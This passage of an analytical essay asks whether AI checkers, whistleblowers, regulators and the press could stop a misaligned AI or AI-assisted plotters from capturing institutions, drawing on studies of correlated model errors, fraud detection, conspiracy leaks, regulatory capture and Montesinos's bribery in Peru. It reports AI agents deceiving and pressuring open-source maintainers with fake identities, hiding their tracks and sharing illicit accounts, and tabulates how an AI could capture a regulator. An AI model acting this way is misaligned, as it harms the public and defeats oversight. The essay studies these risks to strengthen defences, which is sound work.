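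Leaderboards can exaggerate how often models make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes a test of more than 12,000 questions in which 37 models all failed the same 160. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did so on six others. Flaws in the test explained these results. Multiple-choice questions also make models more likely to match when they are wrong, because there are few wrong answers to choose from.

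The pattern persists with newer models and open-ended questions. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including some of the strongest models of mid-2026. Every model failed on the same 5.2% of problems. A standard calculation based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted about 2.1%. Chen proves that the failure rates of pairs do not, in general, determine how often a whole group fails together. In the table above, likewise, the shared cause barely changes the joint failure rate of two checks but accounts for most of it with five. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, however, and some of them may have been hard enough to defeat any checker.

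Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used a standard formula from survey research, in which *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

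Nine judges with a correlation (*r*) of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise that number above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, compared with fewer than 0.1% expected from independent judges. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time.

By the same measure, panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of questions. So people share mistakes too, but these panels were roughly twice as independent as the models. The comparison may favor the human panels, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

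Choosing models from different families did little in one study to keep them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge claims as true or false, and in part of the study they read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the verdicts were read a second way.

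The reason is that two checkers can fail together by coincidence as well as through a shared cause. If each accepts a fraction *p* of false claims and their errors have correlation *r*, the fraction that both accept is:

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

Lowering *r* reduces only the second term. A less similar checker can even make things worse if it makes more mistakes. With two checkers, accuracy may therefore matter more than variety, but with many, shared causes of error dominate.

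All these studies measure unintentional mistakes. They don't show that models from different companies would cooperate to deceive anyone, and two models that fail on the same mathematics problem may have different goals. An outside captor could still exploit shared mistakes by revising a misleading document until its own copies of the models all accepted it. A misaligned model working inside several offices would be a different problem, because it could give good answers on every test and mislead its users only in the few cases that affected its goals.

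### One model in many offices

In the extreme case, five government institutions, including the ministry, auditor and court, all use the same model to check for attempts at capture. If the model misses 20% of attempts and all five pass on its verdict, the five together also miss 20%. They protect no better than a single check, even though each has its own staff. An update from the model's supplier could also change how all five behave at once.

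Narayanan and Kapoor use this danger as an argument against policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few companies. They argue that fewer suppliers would mean more users of each model, and compare the result to the 2000s, when computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Researchers who fear a misaligned AI might reply that a few suppliers are easier to watch and that wider access makes such an AI harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some resilience measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

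To find out how exposed it is, a government would need a record of the model underneath each AI product it uses, who can update that model, and which other public bodies depend on it. A list of its AI contracts would not be enough, because two offices could buy products under different brands and unknowingly rely on nearly the same system. On one leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

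### Rival AI systems as extra checks

AI could also strengthen the checks. A small newspaper cannot read every planning file, but it could have an AI read them all and pass the strange ones to a reporter. An opposition party could do the same with the government's contracts, and a court could use AI to test a ministry's technical claims without hiring a team of experts.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, supports a version of this idea in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. She worries mainly about a small group of people using AI to concentrate power, and one remedy she favours is giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. She expects journalists and judges to need AI anyway, because there will be too much material to follow without it. How the Supreme Court gets its information in ten or twenty years may therefore matter more than what the public thinks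 of AI.

How much such a check helps depends on whether it avoids the shared cause of failure. In the earlier example, adding five more checks with the same weakness left the joint failure rate at 2%. Adding one check that also missed 20% of attempts, but for unrelated reasons, would lower the rate to about 0.4%. An experienced clerk who reads the original files might provide such a check, even if they made more mistakes than the AI.

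To be independent in this sense, a rival AI would need its own evidence as well as a different model. If the court's system reads only the ministry's summary, it cannot find what the summary left out, however well it reasons. Madison's point about judges' pay also applies. A court that relies on the ministry to pay for its AI, or on a supplier that the ministry can pressure, may lose the system when it is most useful. The systems should also have no private channel for coordinating.

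The people using the AI need a reason to look for faults, and opposition parties and newspapers have a stronger one than an internal auditor does. Madison relied on officials' ambition to make each office defend its own powers. An AI model has no such ambition by default, so the ambition has to come from its users. A politician who hopes to win the next election will ask the model harder questions than an auditor would.

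Some of these arrangements strengthen one check by weakening another. Hadshar's example is government oversight of AI companies, which might stop a company from seizing power but could also make it easier for officials to abuse theirs. Audits for secret loyalties in AI models could also expose a hidden mechanism that a well-meaning company might have built to disable its systems if a government misused them.

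Institutions can partly measure in advance how often their checks would all fail together. Bunn recommended learning from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into nuclear sites. A government could similarly plant false documents and count how often they get past every check. Testing each office separately, or even in pairs, would not reveal this rate.

Gorbett and colleagues propose an easier test that needs no answer key. The test gives two models a claim and its opposite, such as "the bid met the deadline" and "the bid missed the deadline". If both models accept both statements, they must share a mistake. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, the test detects no error, so it would not catch a misaligned AI that told every office the same consistent lie.

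## Would people inside refuse to help, or report what they saw?

An AI that fools the auditor and the tribunal still has to work among people. In a captured planning office, a clerk types the permits, a junior planner reads the drainage reports, and someone in accounts sees the invoices. Sceptics expect at least one of them to refuse to help, or to tell a manager, the police or a newspaper.

Four things have to go right for a witness to stop the captor. The witness has to see something odd, such as a flood report that leaves out a river, recognise it as wrongdoing rather than a mistake, and refuse to help or report it. Then somebody with the power to act has to believe them. If each step has a 70% chance of going right, one witness has a 24% chance of stopping the captor (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Five witnesses acting independently would have about a 75% chance, and ten about 94%. These figures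 are illustrative and probably too high, since colleagues often report to the same manager, who may disbelieve all of them. Still, the sceptics' claim depends heavily on how many people are close enough to see what is happening.

### How much fraud comes to light

Researchers have better figures for fraud than for capture. In both, someone uses an organisation for a private purpose and hides this from the people around them.

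Counting the frauds that people catch doesn't show how many they miss. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, addressed this problem by studying the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies until late 2001, when its client Enron fell into scandal. Andersen's other clients then had to find new auditors. Those auditors, along with journalists and investors betting on a fall in share prices, had strong reasons to search the companies' accounts for fraud. Dyck and colleagues counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them.

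Searchers exposed roughly three times as many frauds per company among Andersen's clients as elsewhere. If those clients were as honest as other companies, which fits earlier findings that Andersen was no laxer than its rivals, then at most about a third of the frauds elsewhere came to light. The best estimate for normal times is a third, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. The true share could be lower, because the searchers probably missed some frauds too. Other definitions of fraud gave figures between 29% and 52%. Nearly all of these cases were alleged frauds that never reached a verdict, so courts had not established intent.

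The estimate covers detection by anybody, including auditors and regulators. The best source on the part that staff play is *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) on 2,402 cases its members investigated. Tips exposed 43% of these frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so roughly a quarter of the frauds surfaced through an employee's tip. This supports the sceptics' view that people matter as well as formal controls. Having a formal way to report fraud also seems to help, as the typical fraud lasted 11 months in organisations that had one and 17 months in those that didn't.

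The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted 8 months, those by managers 14, and those by owners and executives 23. There is no sign here that extra accomplices led to quicker exposure. The typical duration was 12 months whether one person, two, or three or more took part, although the largest groups caused almost six times the losses of a lone fraudster. The groups may differ in other ways, however. For example, people may collude mostly in schemes that are easier to hide.

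ACFE studied only detected frauds, so its 12-month figure doesn't cover those that continue undiscovered. If capture followed the same pattern as fraud, a captor would be more likely than not to escape notice, and one that was caught would typically have had a year to work, which is long enough to grant permits for buildings that nobody will later pull down.

Colleagues might also find an AI harder to suspect than a person. Investigators reported that 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one warning sign in their behaviour. If an AI wrote to the office posing as a consultancy, colleagues could observe only its messages.

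### How long can a group keep a secret?

The people who know most about a plot are those taking part in it. The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how likely they are to give it away. He wanted to test popular theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, which would have required a huge number of people to keep quiet. His formula is:

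*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

*L* is the chance of exposure within *t* years, *N* is the number of people who know the secret, and *p* is the chance that a given person leaks it in a given year. The chance that one person stays silent for a year is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *N* do is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that somebody leaks during the year. Grimes treats that as a steady yearly rate of exposure and uses the exponential to convert it into *L*.

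Grimes assumes that a single leak, deliberate or accidental, ends the plot. He also assumes that leaks happen independently, so one person speaking out doesn't make colleagues more likely to do the same. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which restates the model, calls the process memoryless, meaning that a secret is as likely to leak in its tenth year as in its first.

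To estimate *p*, Grimes used three secrets that had come out:

- The US National Security Agency (NSA) spied on internet users for about six years before Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013. The agency had about 30,000 staff.
- The US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis in the Tuskegee study for about 25 years. Grimes put the number of people involved at 6,700.
- The FBI kept using forensic methods that it had reason to know were unsound for about six years. Grimes counted 500 people.

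Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out, and solved for *p*. In the NSA case, a 50% chance over six years means a yearly rate of about 0.12, or about 4 in a million for each of the 30,000 staff. The Tuskegee study gave almost the same figure, but the FBI case gave 245 in a million. He used the lowest estimate, 4.09 in a million, to give the conspirators every advantage.

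| People who know | Chance of exposure in five years, at Grimes's lowest rate | At his highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 500 | 1% | 44% |
| 2,500 | 5% | 90% |

Grimes (2016) published *Correction* five weeks after the original paper to fix an error in the formula for plots whose membership changes over time, for instance because ageing conspirators die. The original formula implied that the chance of exposure by a given date could fall as that date moved later, which is impossible. The correction does not change *p*, and the formula above is still right for a group of constant size.

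Large plots therefore tend to leak, which helps the sceptics if capturing an institution takes thousands of people who know what is going on. Leaks offer very little protection against a small group. At the lowest leak rate, ten people would have to keep a secret for about 17,000 years before the chance of exposure reached 50%. Grimes suspects that secrets last more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet. He also counts only people who know enough to reveal the deception, which would leave out a freelancer who delivers an AI's documents in good faith.

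It is hard to know how far to trust *p*. Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that nobody can count the secrets that have never come out. Exposed conspiracies may be leakier than hidden ones, which would make Grimes's estimates too high. Grimes admits this is possible but thinks his generous headcounts, which lower *p*, outweigh it. If only 1,000 of the NSA's staff had known about the spying, *p* would be 30 times higher. Nobody can tell which error is larger. The highest of Grimes's three estimates is also 60 times the lowest.

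ACFE's cases suggest that the formula also leaves out an important group, the people outside a plot who might report it. A lone fraudster has no accomplices who could leak, yet the lone fraudsters in ACFE's report typically lasted only a year. Colleagues, customers and suppliers outside the scheme noticed something and spoke up. Against a small plot, such bystanders are a much better defence than the plotters' consciences.

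### A workforce that doesn't refuse

In the past, anyone who wanted to control a whole state needed many other people to do the work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, and that this reliance spreads power through society. A president who wants to jail opponents needs officials to draw up the lists and police officers to make the arrests, and the plan can fail if enough of them refuse.

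Davidson and colleagues expect that leaders will no longer need human help once AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning and hacking. A leader could then replace staff with AI systems loyal to the leader alone. Strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little, because AI could do the strikers' work. The leader could eventually replace even loyal supporters, who would then have no way to bargain.

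They also describe secret loyalties, in which the head of an AI company could have its systems trained to appear law-abiding while serving that person's interests. Since a few compromised systems can supply a whole AI workforce, the hidden loyalty could spread to every office that used those systems.

The argument is about what would become possible. Davidson and colleagues worry most about armed forces, where the coup would involve force, but the argument also applies to a tax office. If ten people and an AI can do the work of a thousand officials, there are 990 fewer people who might object.

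One weakness is that the leader has to replace the staff first, and the people who sign the contracts, install the software and dismiss the old staff can still refuse. Davidson and colleagues reply that competition could push institutions, especially armed forces, to adopt AI quickly and without adequate safeguards. They also don't regard AI systems' loyalty to one person as inevitable. They recommend rules for how leaders may use AI, audits for secret loyalties, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. An AI clerk that reliably declined unlawful orders would be another obstacle for the leader.

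### When the AI is the captor

The plotters in that argument are human, but if the captor were a misaligned AI, there might be no human who knew the secret. A company head who orders a secret loyalty can confess, and so can the engineer who builds it in. But when a developer makes a misaligned AI by accident, nobody at the company has a plot to reveal. With no conspirators (*N* = 0), Grimes's formula gives a zero chance of exposure, whatever the value of *p*.

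An AI would also start in a weaker position than a president, because it holds no office and cannot dismiss officials who might object. But any human helpers it needed could be unaware of the plan.

The AI's accomplices might be copies of itself. Copies with the same training may share the same aims, and they have no family to confide in or career to protect. But they are also likely to share the same weaknesses, so a line of questioning that made one copy reveal the plan would probably work on the others. Grimes's assumption that people leak independently would be badly wrong for such copies, which could help either the AI or the investigators.

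An AI also leaves records that human plotters can avoid. Two officials can plan a fraud while walking in a park, but an AI runs on computers that belong to somebody else, and the owner can keep its messages and much of its intermediate work. These records could be a stronger safeguard than conscience, but only if somebody reads and understands them in time.

### Would bystanders notice that an AI was steering them?

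If an AI has few accomplices or none, most of the protection has to come from bystanders. An AI that already works inside an office can make their task harder by never asking anyone to do anything improper. An official would then have no bribe to refuse, and would have to notice that the AI's advice was slanted.

An early experiment, Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024), tested whether people could notice an AI manipulating them. Participants made fictional business decisions that involved more information than they could absorb without an AI's help. The researchers told the AI to steer them towards the wrong decision without looking suspicious. Some versions pushed harder than others, and a control version did not try to influence anyone. Afterwards, participants rated how suspicious the AI had seemed.

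People who used the most aggressive version made the correct decision less often, but they also became more suspicious. The subtler versions had no statistically significant effect on decisions. Many participants noticed the attempt or found it when they checked the AI's work, while others accepted its advice without question. Anthropic concluded that apathy or excessive trust, rather than skilful manipulation, might explain the wrong decisions.

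This gives the sceptics some support, since steering strong enough to work also aroused suspicion. But the experiment was small, and the models Anthropic tested, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are far weaker than those of 2026. In the chatbot study by Velez and colleagues, the closest recent evidence, users sensed only a slight bias, but the covert argument also barely changed their views. A steady slant on one subject, spread over hundreds of small decisions, could be harder to notice than a single bad recommendation. An official who checked every file would have a good chance of finding it, but would lose most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

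AI reviewers could do some of the checking. In another of Anthropic's 2024 tests, one model tried to insert harmful flaws into computer code without being caught by a second model reviewing it. The attacker succeeded about 10% of the time when Claude 3 Opus was the reviewer, and about 1% when the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet was. An office that replaced its human reviewers with AI could therefore still have some defence, as long as the reviewer was not working towards the same aim as the attacker.

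### Speaking up and being believed

In these experiments, people lost nothing by saying they were suspicious. In a real office, an employee who reports a colleague or a useful system may lose a promotion, friends or their job. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the work of the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members lose little and gain a lot by leaving. People should expect someone to talk when a conspiracy is highly defectible, but otherwise silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

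An AI could discourage people from reporting it without threatening anyone. If its advice has helped a planning officer work faster and earn a better reputation, reporting it means giving up the tool and admitting that they wrongly trusted it for months. The officer may also be unsure that anything improper happened, and would gain little from a false alarm.

Officials may also report a problem and be ignored by those with the power to act. In the FBI case, the chemist Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors about unsound forensic work between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. Grimes counts this as a secret that lasted six years, although Whitehurst was objecting throughout. Much the same happened in Britain's Post Office scandal, when branch managers complained about faulty accounting software.

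A captor can therefore survive a leak. Hagen points out that it may be enough for most of the people who matter to disbelieve the story or feel powerless to act on it. Physical proof can change that, as when a leaked video of a bribe helped bring down Peru's government in 2000. A clerk who suspected an AI would probably have less clear evidence, perhaps a pattern across thousands of memos that each looked reasonable.

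The outcome would also depend on who received the complaint. When employees in ACFE's cases reported fraud to a person instead of using a hotline, they most often went to their direct supervisor. If the supervisor then asked the office's AI to assess the complaint, the AI would be helping to judge a complaint about itself.

### Three attacks on volunteer software projects

Open-source software projects are small institutions that have already faced this kind of pressure. Anyone can propose a change to the code, and maintainers, often volunteers, decide whether to accept it. Their decisions matter because companies and governments build other software on the code. Nearly all the work happens in writing between people who may never meet, which suits an AI well.

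The best-known attack, on a widely used compression tool called xz, was apparently carried out by humans. Someone using an invented name spent about two years as a helpful contributor and became a maintainer, then added a backdoor that would have let outsiders into many of the world's servers. In March 2024 an engineer who did not work on xz noticed that logging in to a computer took slightly longer than it should. He investigated, found the backdoor and published the evidence. People readily believed him because anyone with the skill could examine the code, and other experts quickly confirmed what he had found. But the project's own maintainer had missed the backdoor, and its discovery depended on one person's curiosity.

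In February 2026 an AI agent reportedly proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. After a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published an article attacking him. Outsiders could not easily establish how much the agent's owner had directed it. The maintainer did not give way, but the incident shows how an AI could make it harder for people to refuse. A group of agents could write a hostile article about every official who turned them down, which one person with a grudge probably would not do.

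The third case is better documented because it happened during a government test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models, gave AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

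In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and it was trying to complete a task that was hard and, in some runs, set up incorrectly.

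The people the AI approached responded as the sceptics would expect. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious examined it safely in an isolated environment. AISI's security staff separately noticed unusual data leaving a test system and shut down every run within an hour of the alert, three days after the unauthorised activity began. AISI found no resulting harm, but concluded that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

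Other AI agents did not help expose the plot. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and material it had created. Later agents found and used these. This weakens the hope that AI staff would report one another by default, although the agents had not planned a conspiracy.

The model's own judgement about harm did not reliably hold it back either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was especially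 marked in Mythos 5. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new model attempted such attacks more often than two of its predecessors.

The two AI agents failed where the xz attackers had nearly succeeded, most likely because the attackers were more patient. The attackers built trust for years before doing anything harmful, while the agents met a refusal within days and responded with pressure. Mythos 5 was trying to finish a test, so its failure is little evidence of how an AI would do if it were willing to be useful for two years first.

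Maintainers are also better placed to refuse than most officials. They can read the code, ask strangers to test it, and leave a doubtful change waiting for months. A planning officer usually works from a summary, must meet a deadline, and faces an applicant who can appeal against a refusal.

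## What do regulatory capture and corruption show?

The maintainers who rejected the malicious code had nothing to gain by accepting it, but regulators often gain from the goodwill of the industry they oversee. The industry can help them with difficult technical work now and give them good jobs later, and they can usually accept both legally. Regulatory capture is therefore the nearest human precedent for an AI that never asks anyone to do anything improper. Corruption is a closer precedent for an AI with money to spend, and Peru and South Africa provide two unusually well-documented cases.

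### How an industry wins over its regulator legally

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. One of his examples was the American limit on oil imports, which he thought cost the country at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. Shared among roughly 200 million Americans, that was about $25 each, too little to make most people study oil policy or campaign about it. The limit was worth as much as $2.5 billion in cash to the oil companies, which gave them a strong reason to defend it.

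Elections do little to correct this, because voters choose a representative for many policies at once. A politician who denies ten industries their privileges makes ten determined enemies, while the voters who benefit hardly notice. Industries give the parties votes and resources in return for these privileges, sometimes legally and indirectly. Stigler suspected that so many politicians were lawyers because a company could reward them by sending business to their law firms, but would have to bribe a politician who was a doctor.

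He also explained that industries often ask for rules instead of money because a cash subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it, while a licensing rule keeps them out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let any new airline start flying the main routes since its creation in 1938.

Stigler's own statistics gave his theory mixed support. As he predicted, American states in the early 1930s allowed heavier trucks where many farmers owned trucks and where trucks threatened the railways less. His figures on when states began to license barbers, dentists and other occupations fitted the theory much less well. A ProMarket retrospective fifty years later still recommended the article but called its most famous line, about industries acquiring regulation, an overstatement.

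Later economists looked more closely at how this influence works. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews models of lobbying with information, pressure on officials, influence over committees and the "revolving door" between regulators and industry. Information gives companies influence because a regulator assessing a new drug or a complicated loan often needs facts that only the company has, and the company can choose which facts to supply and how to present them.

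The revolving door can influence regulators without any agreement. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz model a firm that can reward a friendly regulator with either a secret bribe or a later job. The job has an advantage for the firm because other regulators can see it and learn, without being made an offer, that the firm rewards friendly regulators. Ordinary anti-corruption measures then achieve little, since there may be no deal for an investigator to find. Zingales (2014) argues more generally, in *Preventing Economists' Capture*, that capture would be easier to fight if it were due only to illegal behaviour.

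### Which of these methods could an AI use?

An AI could use some of these methods directly, while others need a person or a company to act for it.

| Method | What the captor needs | Could an AI use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying information | Knowledge or analysis that the office lacks | Yes, most easily if the office already uses it for research |
| Changing how officials see a problem | Long and friendly contact | Partly, through daily advice, though not through dinners or old friendships |
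| Political donations | Money and a legal donor | Only through a company or a person |
| Later jobs | An employer that officials expect to keep its word | Only through a company with a reputation |
| Threats | Lawyers or publicity | It could publish attacks itself, but would need a company to sue |
| Bribes | Money and a safe way to deliver it | Yes, with a helper or an online payment, at some risk of exposure |

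The methods in the first two rows are the most worrying, because an AI could use them without offering anyone a job or money. The legal scholar James Kwak calls the second method cultural capture. Regulators who share an industry's assumptions may sincerely believe that doing what the industry wants serves the public. Zingales asks whether the economists who advise regulators have been captured too, which would bias even an honest regulator. If those economists did their research with the same AI, the AI could influence the regulator without any direct contact.

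The revolving door is much harder for an AI to use. A bank can credibly promise to reward a regulator in five years because it has rewarded others before. An unknown company controlled by an AI has no such record, and the AI may not be running in five years. An established company that depended on an AI for its decisions could make the same promise, but its human managers would have to keep approving the rewards.

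Stigler's theory also suggests an advantage for AI. Industries with many companies struggle to fund lobbying because each company can benefit without contributing. Copies of one AI with the same goal would not have this problem. But Stigler also expected small, scattered interests to do better when it became easier for citizens to inform themselves and express their views. A household's own AI assistant could read the oil-import rules in seconds and tell the family how much the rules cost them. Whether AI makes capture easier therefore depends partly on whether the people harmed by capture also have good AI and ask it about rules like these.

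### How would anyone prove capture?

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people are far too quick to infer capture when an industry benefits from a decision, since almost any rule benefits somebody. Their example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to come to share the railways' view as it grew older. The letter proves only that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence that it happened.

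Later writers made this mistake about the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting. They blamed established stations that wanted to keep rivals out. David Moss and Jonathan Decker checked the records and found no sign that the stations had applied improper pressure. Every major interest group had supported the decision, including listeners, who would otherwise have faced higher costs and worse reception.

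Carpenter and Moss would accept a claim of capture only if it does three things:

- It sets out what the public interest would have required, in terms specific enough for others to dispute.
- It shows that policy moved away from this and towards the industry's interest.
- It shows that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture by what is left for the public. Moss and Carpenter, in the same book's *Conclusion*, put this as a simple sum. Let *B* be the benefit of a regulation, *K* its ordinary cost and *C* the loss that capture causes. In the simplest case, capture is weak while

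*B* − *K* − *C*

remains above zero, and strong once it falls below. Suppose a safety rule brings benefits of $100 million and costs $60 million. If the industry's influence destroys $30 million of the benefit, the public still gains $10 million and should keep the rule while trying to repair it. If the influence destroys $50 million, the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one.

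Carpenter and Moss believe that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. This helps the sceptics, because it means many regulators still do useful work under constant pressure from rich and skilful industries. They credit defences that are often overlooked, such as judicial review, the press, independent experts, and staff whose job is to argue against the agency's preferred view. But the evidence is limited and comes mostly from American agencies. Carpenter and Moss also accept that their demanding test for capture may miss real cases.

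The test would probably miss more cases of capture if the captor were an AI. Investigators can look for an industry's intentions in its emails and meetings. A misaligned AI might leave similar evidence in its intermediate work, but an office can also drift towards whatever its supplier's system optimises without anybody intending it. That drift would fail the third part of the test, which requires intent, even if the public lost just as much. For AI, it makes more sense to start with the second part, comparing an office's decisions before and after it adopted the system, and look for intent afterwards.

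Most older research concerned industries that wanted rules to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss think businesses now more often press for weaker rules or enforcement, which the two call corrosive capture. An AI that wanted to avoid oversight would have the same aim. It might only need to persuade a busy inspector to look elsewhere, and the skipped inspection would leave little for anyone to investigate.

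### What Montesinos paid in Peru

Peru in the 1990s had a constitution, elections, courts, an opposition and a private press. President Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed enough people in these institutions to stop them from checking Fujimori's power. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) reconstructs how much he paid from 1998 to 2000, the regime's last three years, when his main goal was to win Fujimori a third term. This was possible because Montesinos demanded receipts and written contracts, and filmed himself handing over the money.

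| Check | What he needed | Typical monthly price | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | A majority | $5,000–$20,000 per politician | Under $300,000 |
| Courts | Majorities on key courts and friendly judges in sensitive cases | $5,000–$10,000 per senior judge | About $250,000 |
| Television | Every widely watched channel | $500,000–$1.5 million for each of the three largest | Over $3 million |

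The figure for judges involves a lot of guesswork because many records are missing. Even so, the whole operation cost less than $4 million a month, or somewhere above $40 million a year, in a country of about 28 million people.

Congress was cheap because Montesinos could choose whom to buy. Fujimori's party had won 51 of the 120 seats in 2000 and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change sides and five more to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. Because he had two more defectors than he needed, none of them could demand a fortune by threatening to leave. He didn't need every judge either, since three of the five on the Supreme Court were enough to win a case. By 1997 the government had also moved 73% of the judiciary to provisional posts, from which it could dismiss them.

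Television was different because one independent channel could ruin the scheme. As one general told Montesinos and his associates, "If we do not control the television we do not do anything." Each owner could therefore ask for a large share of what Montesinos stood to gain, however many of the others he had already bought. McMillan and Zoido add that through television, millions of people could learn of a crime at once, each knowing that the others knew. People are more likely to protest if they expect others to join in.

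McMillan and Zoido express the relation between these checks with a function *V*(*M*, *J*), the value to Montesinos of what he controlled. *M* is 1 if he controlled the media and 0 if he did not, and *J* does the same for the judges:

*V*(1, 1) > *V*(1, 0) > 0, but *V*(0, 1) = 0

Controlling the media was useful to him on its own, and more useful when he also controlled the judges. But controlling the judges was useless if the media were free to expose him. An institution that can expose the failures of the others therefore deserves more protection than they do, whereas the calculation of shared failure treated all checks as equally important.

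The prices are imperfect evidence of this. Television owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars a month might not have interested them. The prices also reflect what Montesinos believed, and he was wrong about Channel N, the channel that mattered most. He did not bribe this small cable station, which had tens of thousands of viewers. He may have thought it harmless, or its owner, the old and financially sound newspaper *El Comercio*, may have been unwilling to sell.

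On 14 September 2000 an opposition politician, Fernando Olivera, played a video at a press conference in a Lima hotel. It showed Montesinos paying a congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 a month to join the government's side. Nobody knows how the tape left Montesinos's office. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down, but Channel N showed the tape repeatedly, and the bribed channels soon showed it too. The government collapsed, and Fujimori resigned by fax from Japan. The authorities arrested Montesinos in Venezuela, and more than 1,400 people from his network faced criminal charges.

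### Where the comparison with Peru stops

Besides paying people, Montesinos ran the secret police, with a budget that Congress could not examine, and tapped the telephones of friends and enemies. His agents hid cameras in a brothel so that he could blackmail its customers. He also ran death squads, though he told a subordinate that violence was usually not worth it.

The government could also punish owners who did not cooperate. Baruch Ivcher, the owner of Channel 2, later said he had refused $19 million for a government veto over his news programmes. After his channel reported on torture by the intelligence service, the government took away his citizenship, and with it his right to own a television station. A compliant judge then gave control of the channel to shareholders who obeyed Montesinos. Other owners knew this when they negotiated their price. An AI outside the state would have no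 citizenship office or secret police to punish a refusal, so it would probably have to pay more and would face more refusals.

AI agents could do other parts of Montesinos's work for a fraction of the cost. He had people transcribing the news around the clock so that he could check whether the television channels kept their promises. He also spent weeks haggling with one politician and met the channels' owners every day to plan the evening news. AI agents could handle the monitoring and much of the correspondence, though a politician selling a vote might insist on meeting someone in person.

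Montesinos taped the people he bribed because no court will enforce a contract for a bribe, and he needed some other hold over them. With the tapes, anyone who betrayed him would be implicated too. But the tapes also became the evidence that brought him down. An AI would have the same difficulty enforcing its bribes. It could make no recordings and accept that some officials would take its money and do nothing, or it could make recordings and risk a leak.

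### What the Guptas did in South Africa

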